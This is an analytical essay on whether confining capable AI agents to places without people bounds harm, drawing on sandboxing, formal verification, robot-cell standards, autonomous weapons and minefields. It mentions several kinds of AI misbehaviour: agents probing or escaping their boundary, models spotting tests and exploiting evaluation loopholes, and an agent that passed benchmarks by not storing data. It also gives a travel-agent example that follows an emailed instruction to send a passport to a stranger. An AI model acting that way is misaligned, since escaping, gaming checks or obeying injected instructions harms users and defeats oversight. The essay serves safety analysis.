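# Whether confining capable AI agents to environments without people limits the harm they can do

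## The proposal and the argument behind it

One proposal for using powerful artificial intelligence (AI) safely is to let AI systems act entirely on their own only in places without people, such as spacecraft, sealed laboratories, automated factories and isolated computer systems. Everywhere else, the systems would either have a person in charge of them or be forbidden to act. The proposal comes from the intuition that a machine cannot hurt people who are not there.

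Much of the proposal's appeal comes from the weaknesses of human supervision, the usual alternative. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review guided by more than 100 experts, describes keeping a "human in the loop" as often impractical. Some decisions come too fast for anyone to check, and people who do check tend to trust the machine too much, which is known as automation bias. Restricting where a system acts seems to avoid both problems, because the owner approves an environment once instead of judging thousands of separate actions.

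"Full autonomy" has several meanings in the literature. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) measures autonomy by how much an agent's designers intend it to do without the user taking part, and ranks systems by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or, at the highest level of autonomy, observer. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of criteria and benchmarks, reserves its highest level for a system that performs all tasks without oversight or control, and adds that no fully autonomous agent is yet in operation. *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* (Adewumi, Alkhaled and colleagues, 2025) calls a system fully autonomous if it can develop its own objectives and no responsible human oversees it. For the proposal, lack of oversight is enough, so an agent left unsupervised for a month with a fixed goal from its owner counts as fully autonomous.

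### Agents, boundaries and channels

A *capable agent* is an AI system that pursues goals over many steps, plans around obstacles and can use unfamiliar tools. A thermostat senses and reacts, so it is an agent in the loose textbook sense, but it does none of these things. Unlike earlier text-producing models, agents take actions. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, attributes their distinct risks to their direct effects on their surroundings and on the systems they connect to.

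A *human-free environment* is a place or computer system where the operator intends nobody to be present, or directly reachable, while the agent acts. Because the definition depends on the operator's intention, a human-free environment can still have someone in it. The definition includes "directly reachable" to account for software, since an agent running in an empty server hall can contact anyone with an email address if it has an email account.

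*Confinement* is the restriction of an agent to one environment by physical, technical or legal means. *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (2016) uses the word more narrowly, for measures built into the AI system, such as a metal box that blocks its radio emissions or code that stops it from moving objects. It uses "containment" for a wider class that includes measures out in the world. In that paper, both are meant to deny the system a decisive strategic advantage, which is a much more limited goal than preventing all harm to people.

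The *boundary* is whatever separates the environment from the rest of the world, such as a wall, a distance or a network restriction. A *channel* is any route, intended or not, by which something inside the boundary affects something outside. Data cables, delivery hatches, leaks in pipes and the reports an agent sends its owner are all channels. An environment with no channels would be of little use, because the results of anything done there could not leave it.

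### Four kinds of empty place

Distance and vacuum separate machines in space from everyone except a handful of astronauts. The older use of these machines is exploration, and *Space AI* (2025) explains that rovers and satellites need some autonomy because signals take time to arrive, the surroundings are uncertain and some decisions cannot wait. The newer use is computing. Forethought's *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* (2026) reports that SpaceX has applied to operate up to one million data-centre satellites, Google has announced its own plan, and a Chinese constellation with 12 working satellites has already run a language model in orbit.

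The main motive for putting data centres in orbit is energy, not safety. Michigan Public's *Big tech's next move is to put data centers in space* (2026) reports that Elon Musk, whose SpaceX had just merged with his AI company, told an audience in March 2026 that the reason was electricity, which is scarce on Earth, while in space the sun always shines. Forethought also treats energy as the main argument, because a solar panel in the right orbit produces roughly three to five times what it would at a good site on the ground. Its analysts doubt that orbit will hold a meaningful share of the world's computing before 2030. An orbital data centre would be empty of people because nobody can go up to replace a failed chip, and in the analysts' model such failures remove about 9 per cent of computing capacity a year.

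A sealed laboratory is used to make or study things that would be dangerous outside, so walls, filters and entry rules separate its contents from the public. If an AI system ran the instruments, the scientists could stay elsewhere, send in instructions and read the results.

Walls, fences and locked doors keep people out of an automated factory, but often only while the machines run, and maintenance crews go in between shifts. Materials also have to enter and goods have to leave, which makes the factory the most porous of the physical settings.

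A *sandbox* is a software environment that keeps a program from affecting systems outside it. It can run on the same machine as somebody's email, because the separation consists of rules that other software enforces. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) lists typical rules for agents: a restricted view of the files, limited network access, and no passwords or other credentials unless someone grants them explicitly. Coding agents already work this way. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) describes how agents like OpenAI's Codex run each task in a cloud sandbox with its own snapshot of the files, network restrictions and a cap on resources, so that one task cannot contaminate another and engineers can trace a failure and undo it. Some writers also apply the term to hardware. The definition in *AI Sandboxes* (2026) covers robots and supervised field trials as well as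 programs, but excludes any environment without a meaningful boundary. One of the paper's examples connects a controller to a model of a warehouse and to a real gripper that handles a contained load.

### From sealed assemblers to sandboxed agents

K. Eric Drexler worked out the idea for nanotechnology in *Engines of Creation* (1986), before capable AI agents existed. He expected engineers to build assemblers, machines that would make objects molecule by molecule, and he feared the ones that could copy themselves, since a single speck of the wrong kind might destroy all life. One obvious tactic was to isolate them "behind multiple walls or in laboratories in space".

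Drexler designed the sealed assembler laboratory for scientists who needed to experiment freely. It is the size of a thumb and plugs into a computer. One end holds a sphere of concentric layers around a workspace no wider than a human hair. From the outside in, the layers are sensors, a thick shell of stressed diamond composite, insulation, a demolition charge of metal and oxidiser, a smaller shell and more sensors. If the sensors detect a breach, the charge burns in a fraction of a second and destroys everything in the workspace, while the diamond shell contains the pressure. Fine wires carry power and signals through the layers, so the user can direct the work inside and watch the results.

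Only information can leave the sphere, so a useful device has to be built outside it. The public first reviews the design's safety, and then limited assemblers, which can make only what their programs specify, build it. Drexler valued the pause this put between design and release. In a later account, the Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology organisation, compares a centimetre of wall around a device a thousandth of a millimetre across to a wall kilometres thick around a person. It also imagines a researcher in Texas running experiments in a laboratory in Maine, whose managers are responsible to the regulator for ensuring that only information leaves.

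Drexler thought containing simple replicators would be no great challenge because they would have no intelligence and nobody would design them to escape. He was much less sure that walls could protect people for long if dangerous replicators were at large. He considered hiding behind a wall or running far away to be brittle defences, and wrote that no fixed wall would be proof against organised malice on a large scale.

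Later writers, including the philosopher David Chalmers, proposed putting the AI system itself in the box. In 2010 Chalmers suggested starting such systems off in a "leakproof" simulated world. By 2026 experts commonly recommended a modest form of the idea. Bengio and colleagues describe sandboxing as an effective way to limit the harm an agent can do, because an agent that cannot post to the internet or edit a computer's files does less damage when it acts unexpectedly. They also note that a sandboxed system cannot directly accomplish certain tasks, and that some applications require a system to act in the world. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, which followed in July, includes among its priorities confining agents to controlled environments so that their mistakes stay contained.

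The proposal goes further than either document because it holds that a sandbox limits harm and also that nobody needs to supervise what happens inside it. Bengio and colleagues treat sandboxing as one safeguard among many and suggest that developers may need to combine several. The Singapore agenda lists sandboxing alongside real-time monitoring and the ability to intervene while an agent is running.

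The boldest version of the proposal comes from a commenter in an online discussion, who suggested moving data centres, mining and manufacturing into space. This would separate AI from the only planet known to suit human life. AI systems might even find it easier to build a future for themselves off Earth than to risk a damaging and uncertain conflict on it, and might be willing to take a thousand years to do so. The commenter conceded that the move would be very difficult, and the remark is a suggestion rather than a plan. The idea of moving industry away from people is older. Open Forum's *AI in orbit?* describes the vision of Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon, who would move all polluting industries off-world and re-zone the Earth for humans and nature, though the aim there is to keep pollution, rather than AI, away from people.

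### Full autonomy nowhere

Other researchers oppose full autonomy in any setting. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) finds no clear benefit in such agents and many foreseeable harms. It cites a 1980 incident in which computer systems falsely indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were heading for North America, and the error was exposed only because people checked one warning system against another. The paper also calls it essential that people have access to the environment an agent operates in, so that they can say no when it strays far from human values and goals. An environment without people, taken literally, deliberately removes some of that access.

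Adewumi and colleagues give 12 arguments for the same position, ranging from existential threat to the social biases that AI systems pick up from their training data. They reject any time limit on this position because some of the arguments will always apply. They accept autonomy below the highest level and demand responsible human oversight, which they align with the "meaningful human control" that others have sought for autonomous weapons.

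The two sides disagree about what makes autonomy dangerous. According to the proposal, danger arises when an unsupervised machine meets a person, so removing people does as much good as supervising the machine. Adewumi and colleagues think the danger lies at least partly in the system, which may replace the goal its makers gave it with another, and keeping it in an empty building does nothing to prevent that. As a compromise, people could watch a confined agent from outside and be able to stop it. That might meet much of the demand for oversight, but it would bring back the supervisor the proposal was supposed to make unnecessary.

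### The argument in five premises

Spelled out, the case for unsupervised agents in empty places rests on five premises.

1. Serious harm requires people within reach.
2. The boundary holds.
3. We can tell that no one is there.
4. The agent's aims pose no danger while it is confined.
5. Nothing gained inside matters outside later.

If all five are true, a capable agent can act with full autonomy in a human-free environment without doing people serious harm.

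The opening intuition rests on the premise about reach. The argument needs a narrow reading of "within reach", on which a person is within reach if he or she is physically present or in direct contact with the agent. An operator can ensure that nobody is within reach in this sense by choosing the right place. If "within reach" instead means open to the agent's influence by any route, the premise is true almost by definition, but it doesn't help the argument, because an agent in an empty building may still be able to affect people on the far side of the planet. Damage to the place itself, such as the wrecking of an empty factory, is a loss to the owner but does not count as serious harm here.

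The boundary holds only if it contains both the agent and any effect of its actions that could do serious harm. Distance is meant to ensure this in orbit, and the diamond shell and demolition charge are meant to ensure it in Drexler's laboratory. For software, *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* states that sandboxing is effective only if all relevant effects are mediated, meaning that each must pass through a mechanism able to block it. The premise must also hold when the agent attacks the boundary from within, since a capable agent plans around obstacles.

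"Human-free" describes only what the operator intends, so the argument needs a separate premise that the environment is in fact empty of people and that someone can know this. How hard this is to establish varies greatly. A cavity the width of a hair is too small to hold a person, but a factory floor may have a technician on it, and a sandbox may have a connection with a person at the other end. Someone also has to know that the environment is empty for as long as the agent is active, because people could enter after an initial check.

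The premise about aims concerns *misaligned* agents, those with aims or dispositions that conflict with what their developers or users intended. It could be true because the agent has no harmful aims while it is confined, or because it has them but cannot act on them. The second possibility depends entirely on the boundary. The agent's aims would hardly matter inside a perfect boundary until it left, but if the boundary is imperfect, preventing harm depends largely on the agent having no aim that getting out would serve.

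The last premise is that nothing an agent accumulates while working alone makes it, or anyone else, more dangerous afterwards. It may accumulate materials, machines, knowledge, designs or copies of itself. The other premises describe only the period of confinement, but most confinement ends, or at least yields something that people then use. Drexler's public review was a way to secure this premise for designs, which left the sealed laboratory only after people had examined them. The suggestion of moving industry off Earth includes no such review, and it would give the machines up to a thousand years to build.

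## What it means to bound harm

A weaker claim than the one the five premises support is that keeping capable agents away from people "limits the risk". This claim might hold even if one of the premises fails, but "limits the risk" can mean that the likely harm falls, that the worst possible harm falls, or that someone can state in advance the most harm the agents could do.

Reducing average harm, reducing the worst possible harm and setting a known limit on harm are different things, as an imaginary chemical plant shows. If the owner replaces the night shift with machines, fewer people get hurt in an average year, but a burst tank would still send the same cloud over the same town. Moving the plant into a desert makes the worst cloud less deadly, but the owner may still not know how many people it could reach. To state a maximum number of deaths, the owner would need something like a limit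 on the quantity of the chemical on site, a calculation that this quantity can't kill anyone more than 200 metres away, and a count of the people who live closer than that. The maximum holds as long as the limit, the calculation and the count are right.

A *bound* on harm is a limit that the amount or probability of harm cannot exceed under stated assumptions. A bound can be too high to be useful, as the world's population is when used as an upper limit on deaths.

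### The four parts of harm

The total harm from a confined agent has four parts. *Inside harm* is injury to people in the environment, such as a technician struck by a robot arm. *Transmitted harm* comes from effects that pass through the boundary while the boundary is working as designed, for instance in the agent's reports or a factory's exhaust air. *Breach harm* occurs when the agent, or something it made, gets past the boundary. *Delayed harm* occurs after confinement ends, when people use a design or machine that the agent produced inside. If an escaped copy of an agent hurts someone a year later, that counts only as breach harm, not also as delayed harm.

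Removing people brings inside harm to zero and does nothing directly to the rest. How much this helps depends on how the harm divides up, as two invented cases show: a welding robot, and a capable agent that does research in a sandbox. Each causes 100 units of expected harm a year with people present. (Expected harm is the size of each possible harm multiplied by its probability, added up.)

| Expected harm per year (invented figures) | Welding robot | Research agent |
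|---|---|---|
| Inside | 90 | 1 |
| Transmitted | 3 | 39 |
| Breach | 1 | 30 |
| Delayed | 6 | 30 |
| Total with people present | 100 | 100 |
| Total with people removed | 10 | 99 |

Keeping people out of the environment might eliminate 90 per cent of the expected harm from a welding robot but only 1 per cent of that from a research agent. These figures are arbitrary, but the contrast is realistic. A welding robot hurts people mainly by hitting or burning them, which is why factories fence such machines off. A research agent affects people almost entirely through what it writes and what others do with it.

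The proposal also removes the supervisor, which could increase the remaining harm. That harm would have to grow tenfold, from 10 units to 100, to cancel the benefit for the welding robot, but only by just over 1 per cent for the research agent.

Worst-case harm depends only on the single worst outcome. For the welding robot, this might be a fire that spreads to the houses next door. Removing people from the factory doesn't rule out such a fire, and perhaps makes it slightly worse, because nobody is there to smell the smoke. So a measure can cut likely harm by 90 per cent without reducing the worst case.

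Harm inside an environment is easy to bound, because an accident in a room cannot injure more people than the room contains. If the room is empty, the bound is zero. But total harm is bounded only if every part of it is bounded.

### Why a low failure rate is not a bound

Even a boundary that rarely fails is likely to be breached if agents are run often enough. If a sandbox has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing on each run, a company that runs agents all day will soon reach 10,000 runs and should expect about ten breaches by then. If the runs are independent, the chance of getting through all 10,000 without a breach is 0.999^10,000, or about 0.005 per cent. The chance of at least one breach passes 50 per cent after 693 runs.

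If each run has a one in 1,000 chance of a breach, the expected number of breaches in 10,000 runs is ten, whether or not the runs are independent. But the chance of at least one breach depends on whether they are. If every breach stems from the same rare flaw, the breaches may all occur close together after many runs without one. A capable agent that keeps notes between runs might also find weaknesses over time, so the failure rate would not stay at one in 1,000.

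An operator who wants to keep the chance of any breach in 10,000 independent runs down to 1 per cent needs a failure rate of about one in a million per run. Two barriers that each fail once in 1,000 runs would achieve this if their failures were independent, because the two rates multiply. Safety engineers routinely use this calculation, but it is less convincing when both barriers depend on the same operating system, or when the agent can work on getting past each of them.

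The failure rate is usually estimated from testing. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) gives the example of an autonomous vehicle that drives a million miles without a test driver stepping in. Its failure rate is then probably below one per million miles. However, a vehicle that fails once per million miles on average would still pass this test about 37 per cent of the time, and reducing that chance to 5 per cent would take about three million miles without a failure. The estimate also assumes that conditions stay the same, but human drivers may become more aggressive around such vehicles once they are used to them.

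A capable agent may behave differently in a test than in real use because it notices the test. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected. If a sandbox has held 10,000 times against an agent that wasn't trying to get out, we still know little about whether it would hold against an agent that was. Even an accurate failure rate doesn't measure how much harm a failure would do.

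### Proving a ceiling

In the strictest sense, a bound comes with a proof. Dalrymple and colleagues propose a family of methods, *guaranteed safe AI*, for producing one. Their aim is to hold dangerous AI systems to standards at least as strict as those for aircraft and nuclear power plants, and they require three components:

- A *world model* is a mathematical description of how the system's actions affect its surroundings.
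- A *safety specification* is a mathematical statement of which effects are acceptable.
- A *verifier* proves that the system meets the specification in every situation the world model allows, or puts an upper limit on the probability that it doesn't.

The upper limit has to be sound, meaning that the probability of failure under the world model is never higher than the stated figure. The paper ranks verifiers from 0 to 10, with ad hoc testing at level 1, automated attempts to fool the system at level 4, and a sound limit on the probability of failure at level 9. Level 10 adds a proof short enough for people to read and check. The world model also has to cover all future effects relevant to the specification and, where feasible, allow for more possibilities than could really occur.

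*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) describes a system with much the same components. In its example, a family hires a travel agency's AI agent to book a three-night trip and obtain a visa. The contract caps spending at €2,000 including fees, allows the passport to be sent only to the consulate, and requires each hotel to have a recorded rating of at least 7 out of 10. The agent runs in a sandbox called the Airlock and can affect the world only through a fixed set of tools. Before each tool use, the agent must supply a proof that the action respects the contract, whatever the tool returns. The Airlock determines what must be proved, checks the proof, and either performs the action or returns an error.

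In a sample session, the agent tries to book a hotel that pays its company a commission. The hotel has no rating yet, so the agent cannot prove that the rating is high enough, and the booking fails. Later the agent tries to send the passport to a stranger, as instructed in an email, and that fails too. The Airlock cannot detect self-interest or trickery, but it doesn't need to, because the proof concerns only the action. The €2,000 spending limit therefore holds even if the agent is hostile, provided that the proof checker, the Airlock's software and the descriptions of the tools are correct. The premise about the agent's aims is unnecessary for any harm that such a proof covers.

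Closed environments appeal to supporters of this approach because they are easier to model. Dalrymple and colleagues note that engineers have written world models by hand where the surroundings are "known or controllable", as they have for aircraft controllers. They think this may be impossible for an AI system that deals directly with human users, the world economy or a sensitive ecosystem. People are especially hard to model, since an accurate model of human behaviour would itself amount to a general AI. They suggest instead that the world model include a set of things a person might do, and that the proof cover every one of them. A robot that shares a room with a technician would have to be safe whatever the technician did, while a proof for a robot in an empty room could leave those cases out.

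In the most closed environment in the paper, an agent interacts only with a theorem prover, a program that checks mathematical proofs. The agent can only add proven facts to a library. Nora Ammann, one of the paper's authors, describes a further restriction in *In response to critiques of guaranteed safe AI*. If the agent must prove that its answer is the only correct one, it can only give that answer or decline. Its choice then conveys at most one bit of information, which leaves almost no room for a hidden message.

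However, a closed environment can still have people in it or depending on it. Aircraft carry passengers, and Ammann's list of suitable applications includes electrical grids and supply chains, on which whole populations depend. She looks for a solid scientific understanding of the domain and the absence of chaotic dynamics. An asteroid that no spacecraft has visited has no people on it, but it is much harder to model than any power station.

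### What the proof leaves out

The main objection is that a proof covers only what the model contains. Andrew Dickson argues this in *Limitations on formal verification for AI safety*, and one of his examples is the Perseverance rover's mission to Mars, where there are no people. Before the rover landed in 2021, engineers used a verification tool to prove that bugs in the onboard software would not cause a failure. They proved nothing about the landing, or about what would happen if the computer short-circuited. About half of Mars missions have failed, and one analysis Dickson cites attributes roughly a fifth of the risk to software. On those figures, perfect software would lower the failure rate from 50 per cent to about 40.

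Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Reality Is the Final Verifier*, call the mismatch between the model and the real world the *model gap*, and the mismatch between what people want and what they wrote down the *requirement gap*. Both contributed to a failure in which an AI agent, given the task of speeding up a key-value store (a simple kind of database), made it six times faster by not storing the data. The program passed every correctness test because the benchmark used predictable values, which it could regenerate on request. Nobody had written down that a database must keep whatever its users put into it (the requirement gap), and real users' data, unlike the benchmark's, is not predictable (the model gap). According to the paper, nobody can generally certify that either gap is closed in an open, changing world, even with a formal proof.

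Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a world model can include its own uncertainty. If the model's probability of being wrong at each step is at most ε, a proof covering n steps still guarantees a probability of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ that the system will be safe in reality. This is the same arithmetic as for the leaky sandbox. With ε at one in 1,000 and n at 10,000, even a flawless proof guarantees only a 0.005 per cent probability of safety. The real probability may be far higher, because a wrong model need not lead to harm, but the proof does not show this. One remedy in the paper is to keep n small by running the system for a limited period, then shutting it down unless it passes verification again.

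Another, weaker reply is that if an AI system can reliably carry out complicated, dangerous plans, it must be possible to model the world accurately enough to prove things about it. This reply is weaker because an attacker needs to understand only one route to harm, while a proof of safety has to cover all of them.

Ammann's better answer is that a model can be sound without being exact. For example, it can put a 50-degree upper limit on a temperature without predicting the temperature itself. She would also add a monitor that compares events with the model's predictions and switches to a more cautious controller when they diverge. A commenter who had attended the workshop behind the original paper called monitoring an excellent idea, but "entirely pointless if you believed that we had a guarantee". That seems hasty, since the guarantee was always conditional and the monitor helps check the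 condition. The commenter's more convincing complaint is that advocates discuss closed, well-understood domains when defending the method's feasibility, but current AI in general when defending its importance.

No one yet has a proof of this kind for the behaviour of the most advanced AI systems. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), the predecessor of the 2026 agenda, states that current methods cannot provide strong assurances about that behaviour, though it includes containment measures in what formal verification might cover. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency funds a programme to extend these methods. Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's May 2026 plan, reports that the programme has moved £18 million from fine-tuning AI models to building verification tools. Ammann now thinks timely international agreement on putting powerful AI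 behind such checks is less likely, and the programme is focusing first on cybersecurity.

The bigger difficulty for confinement is that sealing an environment makes only the inside easier to model, while transmitted, breach and delayed harm all reach people outside. A commenter on *Limitations on formal verification for AI safety* says it is hard but feasible to prove that a program behaves as its author specified. Proving that it will never set off an unknown bug in somebody else's database server, the commenter argues, would require describing every way the rest of the world could come to harm.

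Steve Omohundro, who also co-wrote the original paper, replies that engineers can choose what they need to prove. For DNA synthesis, he proposes that a biosafety board draw up a list of permitted sequences and that the machine provably make nothing else. Verification is then manageable because the machine doesn't have to work out which sequences are dangerous. But how well this bounds harm depends on how well the board's list excludes dangerous sequences.

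For breaches, *Containment Verification* (2026) offers a similarly narrow guarantee. It assumes the AI system could attempt any action, and uses machine-checked proofs to show that the software boundary handles every one safely. The result therefore holds whatever the system has learned and whatever goals it has, provided that boundary events in the formal model match the real system's effects outside, which the paper states as an explicit assumption. If the formal model classes a message as harmless text, the proof doesn't cover what a reader might do in response.

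Delayed harm is the hardest kind for a proof to cover. Limiting how long an agent runs makes verification easier because the proof has to cover fewer steps, but delayed harm occurs after the run ends. Covering it would require a model of what people will later do with everything the agent leaves behind.

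## Where keeping people away already works

Factories fenced off machines long before capable AI agents existed, and armed forces keep most of their autonomous weapons away from civilians. Neither practice relies on a mathematical proof of how the machine will behave. Both practices support the idea of keeping AI agents away from people, but landmines show that the same approach can fail badly.

### The robot cell

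A traditional industrial robot is a heavy arm fixed to the floor. It repeats a programmed movement whether or not anyone is in the way, so factories put it in a *robot cell*, a space laid out to protect people from it. The International Organization for Standardization sets out international requirements for these cells in *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025), the revised second part of its standard ISO 10218.

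In a typical cell, a fence surrounds the arm and the only way in is a gate with an *interlock*, a switch that detects when the gate opens. When a worker opens the gate, the controller stops the arm, which stays still while the gate is open. Closing the gate doesn't restart the arm. Someone first has to check that the cell is empty and press a reset button outside the fence. The standard has separate requirements for restarting and for trapping, because a worker could be kneeling behind the machine when a colleague shuts the gate.

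According to IBF Solutions, a machine-safety consultancy, this automatic stop is mandatory under the 2025 revision. It must end every hazardous function that the protective devices control, and its default reliability level is stricter than that of an emergency stop. A gate switch works even if the worker has forgotten that the robot is on, whereas an emergency button helps only if someone sees the danger and reaches the button in time.

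Some cells have no fence. Machine Design's *Warning! Explicit Content*, a trade-press guide to the standard, explains that a cell must protect people but need not use guards or cages. One alternative is a light curtain, a row of beams that stops the arm when something interrupts them. The curtain has to be far enough away for the arm to stop before anyone reaches it. If a person walks at 1.6 metres per second and the arm takes half a second to stop, the curtain must be at least 0.8 metres from the nearest point the arm can reach, or 3.2 metres if the arm takes two seconds. The builder can calculate this distance because they can measure the arm's stopping time and length.

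People may enter a fenced robot cell, but the arm has to stop when they do. The equipment therefore checks continuously for people, whereas the proposal would have an owner approve the space once as free of people. Limits on a robot's speed, force or distance from people can also prevent injuries without a fence. The main changes listed in ÚNMS SR's *Robotics* (2025), the Slovak edition of the standard, include new safety requirements for these collaborative applications, in which people work close to robots.

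### Deaths around robots

Robots kill few workers. *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017* (Layne, 2023) reports 41 deaths in those 26 years. *Robot Safety, Everything But Routine* (Anandan, 2015) reports 4,585 US workplace deaths from all causes in 2013 alone.

Layne, a researcher at the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), counted deaths by searching short descriptions of fatal work injuries for words such as "robot" and "driverless", and thinks this may have missed some cases. Business Insurance's *Robot safety works both ways* gives an earlier NIOSH figure of 61 deaths for 1992 to 2015, which is higher than Layne's count despite covering a shorter period. The lack of an agreed definition of a robot may explain part of the gap. Even the higher figure is fewer than three deaths a year.

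The number of deaths also stayed between seven and nine in each period of five or six years, while annual installations of industrial robots worldwide rose from about 50,000 to 400,000. If American factories followed the same trend, deaths per robot must have fallen considerably. Better guarding is one possible reason, but Layne had no comparison group of similar robots without guards, so we can't tell from these figures how many lives the fences saved.

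At least 24 of the 41 workers died while someone was doing maintenance on the robot. In 12 of the 17 maintenance cases where Layne could identify the type of work, it was clearing a jam, cleaning a sensor or looking for a fault. The robot was fixed in place in 34 of the 41 cases, so the victim had usually gone to the machine. The descriptions don't show how many victims had entered a fenced cell. Only about a quarter mention a cell, cage or curtain, but many of the others are too brief to rule one out.

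In a death that NIOSH investigated in 1984, a worker entered the cell of a die-casting system without shutting off the power and was struck by the robot's arm. In the first known robot-related death in the United States, at a car plant in 1979, the arm kept working after it hit the victim, and nobody found the worker for another 30 minutes. Keeping people out of a workplace protects bystanders, but it also leaves nobody there to raise the alarm.

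We would expect these figures if guards work well during normal production and much of the remaining danger arises when something goes wrong and a person has to go in. This fits Layne's advice on traditional robots, which is to respect the guarded area and, during non-routine work, to shut the power off completely and lock it out so that nobody can turn it back on.

Non-fatal accidents are more common. *Critical Hazard Factors in the Risk Assessments of Industrial Robots* counts 369 accidents that injured operators in Korea between 2009 and 2019. A person can also be hurt with only part of their body inside the robot's cell. *Robot-related injuries in the workplace*, an analysis of severe injury reports in the United States, calls for guards and collision-avoidance systems that can detect individual limbs.

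ISO 10218 leaves out several of the settings in the proposal. It covers factories, laboratories and warehouses that the public cannot enter, but excludes military, underwater and space applications. It also doesn't cover hazards from explosive surroundings, robots on mobile platforms, or dangerous loads such as molten metal and acid. A robot cell that meets the standard protects people from the moving arm, but may not protect them from a dangerous load the arm is handling.

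The standard requires builders to allow for certain kinds of reasonably foreseeable misuse, which might include a worker climbing the fence to save time. Such misuse doesn't include an ordinary robot searching for its own way past the fence, because ordinary robots don't do that.

### Weapons away from civilians

Since 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross has asked governments for binding rules on autonomous weapons, which it defines as weapons that select and attack targets without further human intervention once someone has activated them. The weapon compares its sensor readings with a stored *target profile*, such as the radar signature of a type of military vehicle, and strikes when they match.

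The ICRC describes current practice in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025). Armed forces typically use autonomous weapons against missiles, radars and warships. Most of these weapons operate only where there are no civilians or civilian objects, or where barriers keep civilians out. Many are fixed in place, and almost all have an operator who watches in real time and can intervene.

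This supports the proposal less than it first seems to. Armed forces keep people away in addition to using supervision, whereas the proposal would keep people away instead of using supervision. Armed forces also keep only civilians away, since a warship has a crew.

The ICRC's reasoning starts from the law of armed conflict, which imposes three main duties on an attacker:

- *Distinction* means attacking only military targets.
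- *Proportionality* rules out attacks whose expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage.
- *Precautions* are all the feasible steps that would spare civilians.

The ICRC holds that only people can make the judgements these duties require. A soldier who fires at a truck can judge that truck at that moment, but the user of an autonomous weapon has to judge before activating it, because they don't know what will trigger it, or exactly when and where.

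The commander must therefore assess in advance every possible strike, whoever or whatever might trigger it, over the whole area and period in which the weapon is active. The commander must also allow for any relevant change they could reasonably foresee, such as refugees arriving on a road that was empty an hour earlier. This requirement is closer to a bound than to a low failure rate, because every possible strike must be lawful, not just the likely ones.

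Nobody can make such an assessment if there are too many possibilities, so the ICRC wants strict limits on the weapon and its surroundings. Using the weapon only where there are no civilians puts fewer people at risk and gives the commander fewer cases to consider. Dalrymple and colleagues prefer closed environments for a similar reason.

The ICRC would also limit autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. A weapon triggered by the signature of a military submarine is unlikely to strike a merchant ship, but one triggered by utility trucks carrying soldiers could easily hit similar trucks carrying families away from the fighting.

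The ICRC wants a treaty that would ban autonomous weapons that target people directly and those whose behaviour and effects the user cannot adequately understand, predict and explain. It would restrict the area, duration and number of attacks by other autonomous weapons, and allow their use only where no civilians or civilian objects are present. A person would have to be able to supervise the weapon and switch it off or, if that isn't feasible, the weapon would have to destroy or neutralise itself.

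The ICRC's earlier *Submission on Autonomous Weapon Systems to the United Nations Secretary-General* (2024) was less strict about place. It asked for limits on location, time and situation, partly to avoid concentrations of civilians. It also defined self-deactivation as the irreversible exhaustion of an essential component such as a battery, so a weapon that deactivates this way becomes inert even if everyone has forgotten about it.

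The proposed ban on unpredictable weapons is a problem for anyone who cites military practice in favour of unsupervised agents, because it would apply in all circumstances, even over an empty desert. The ICRC thinks weapons that use machine learning to change how they function after activation are likely to be indiscriminate by nature. A weapon that made its own plans and used unfamiliar tools would probably also fall under the ban. On this view, a remote location makes a machine acceptable only if the machine is predictable.

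The ICRC also warns that the limits on where these weapons operate and what they attack are loosening. Armed forces are rapidly adding AI to targeting, developing swarms and widening the range of targets and situations. One example is the *loitering munition*, which can circle an area until it finds something to attack.

Part of the explanation may be the shift from defence to attack. A ship's defensive gun can fire at missiles approaching over open water, but an offensive weapon has to be used where the enemy is, which in cities is often close to civilians. There may be similar pressure to use capable agents around people, because much of the work people want from them involves others. An owner who starts with an agent in a sealed laboratory may soon want one in a hospital.

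Governments disagree about how far existing law imposes these limits, which is one reason the ICRC wants a treaty. Its president and the UN secretary-general called for negotiations to finish by 2026. The ICRC argues that bans work best before a weapon is in use, citing the 1868 ban on certain exploding bullets and a later ban on blinding lasers.

### Minefields

Mines are very simple autonomous weapons, because a person or vehicle sets them off without anyone deciding to attack. They are also the clearest case in which keeping people away did not work.

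States first restricted mines at sea. A 1907 convention required the designers of automatic contact mines to make them harmless once the user lost control of them. States did not agree on rules for landmines until 1980. They soon judged those rules inadequate, and in 1996 they required fencing, monitoring and other measures to protect civilians, and limited how long mines could remain operable. A year later, as the ICRC recounts, an overwhelming majority of states decided that even this was insufficient for anti-personnel mines and banned them.

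The fence around a minefield needs continual maintenance, and the mines can stay dangerous after that maintenance stops. Soldiers may lay and fence a minefield in a few days, then lose the ground, move on or go home. Civilians who fled the fighting come back when it ends because they need their fields and roads. By then the fence may have fallen down or been taken for firewood, and nobody may be left to monitor it.

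Mines also lack the safeguard of a robot cell, where the arm stops when someone opens the gate. If the fence around a minefield fails, a person who walks in can set off a mine, and nothing else makes the mine safe unless its designer gave it a limited life.

The ICRC reports a vast decrease in mine victims since the ban, although mines have not disappeared and some military powers won't give them up before their potential adversaries do. The ban covers only mines that a person can trigger, so anti-vehicle mines remain legal. The 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions bans weapons that scatter small explosives. It exempts a weapon only if it carries fewer than ten of them, and each one aims at a single object and has electronic mechanisms to destroy and deactivate itself.

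### Why empty places fill up

The owner of a place without people can forbid entry but can't remove people's reasons for going in. Workers enter robot cells to fix jammed machines, and families return to minefields because they need the land.

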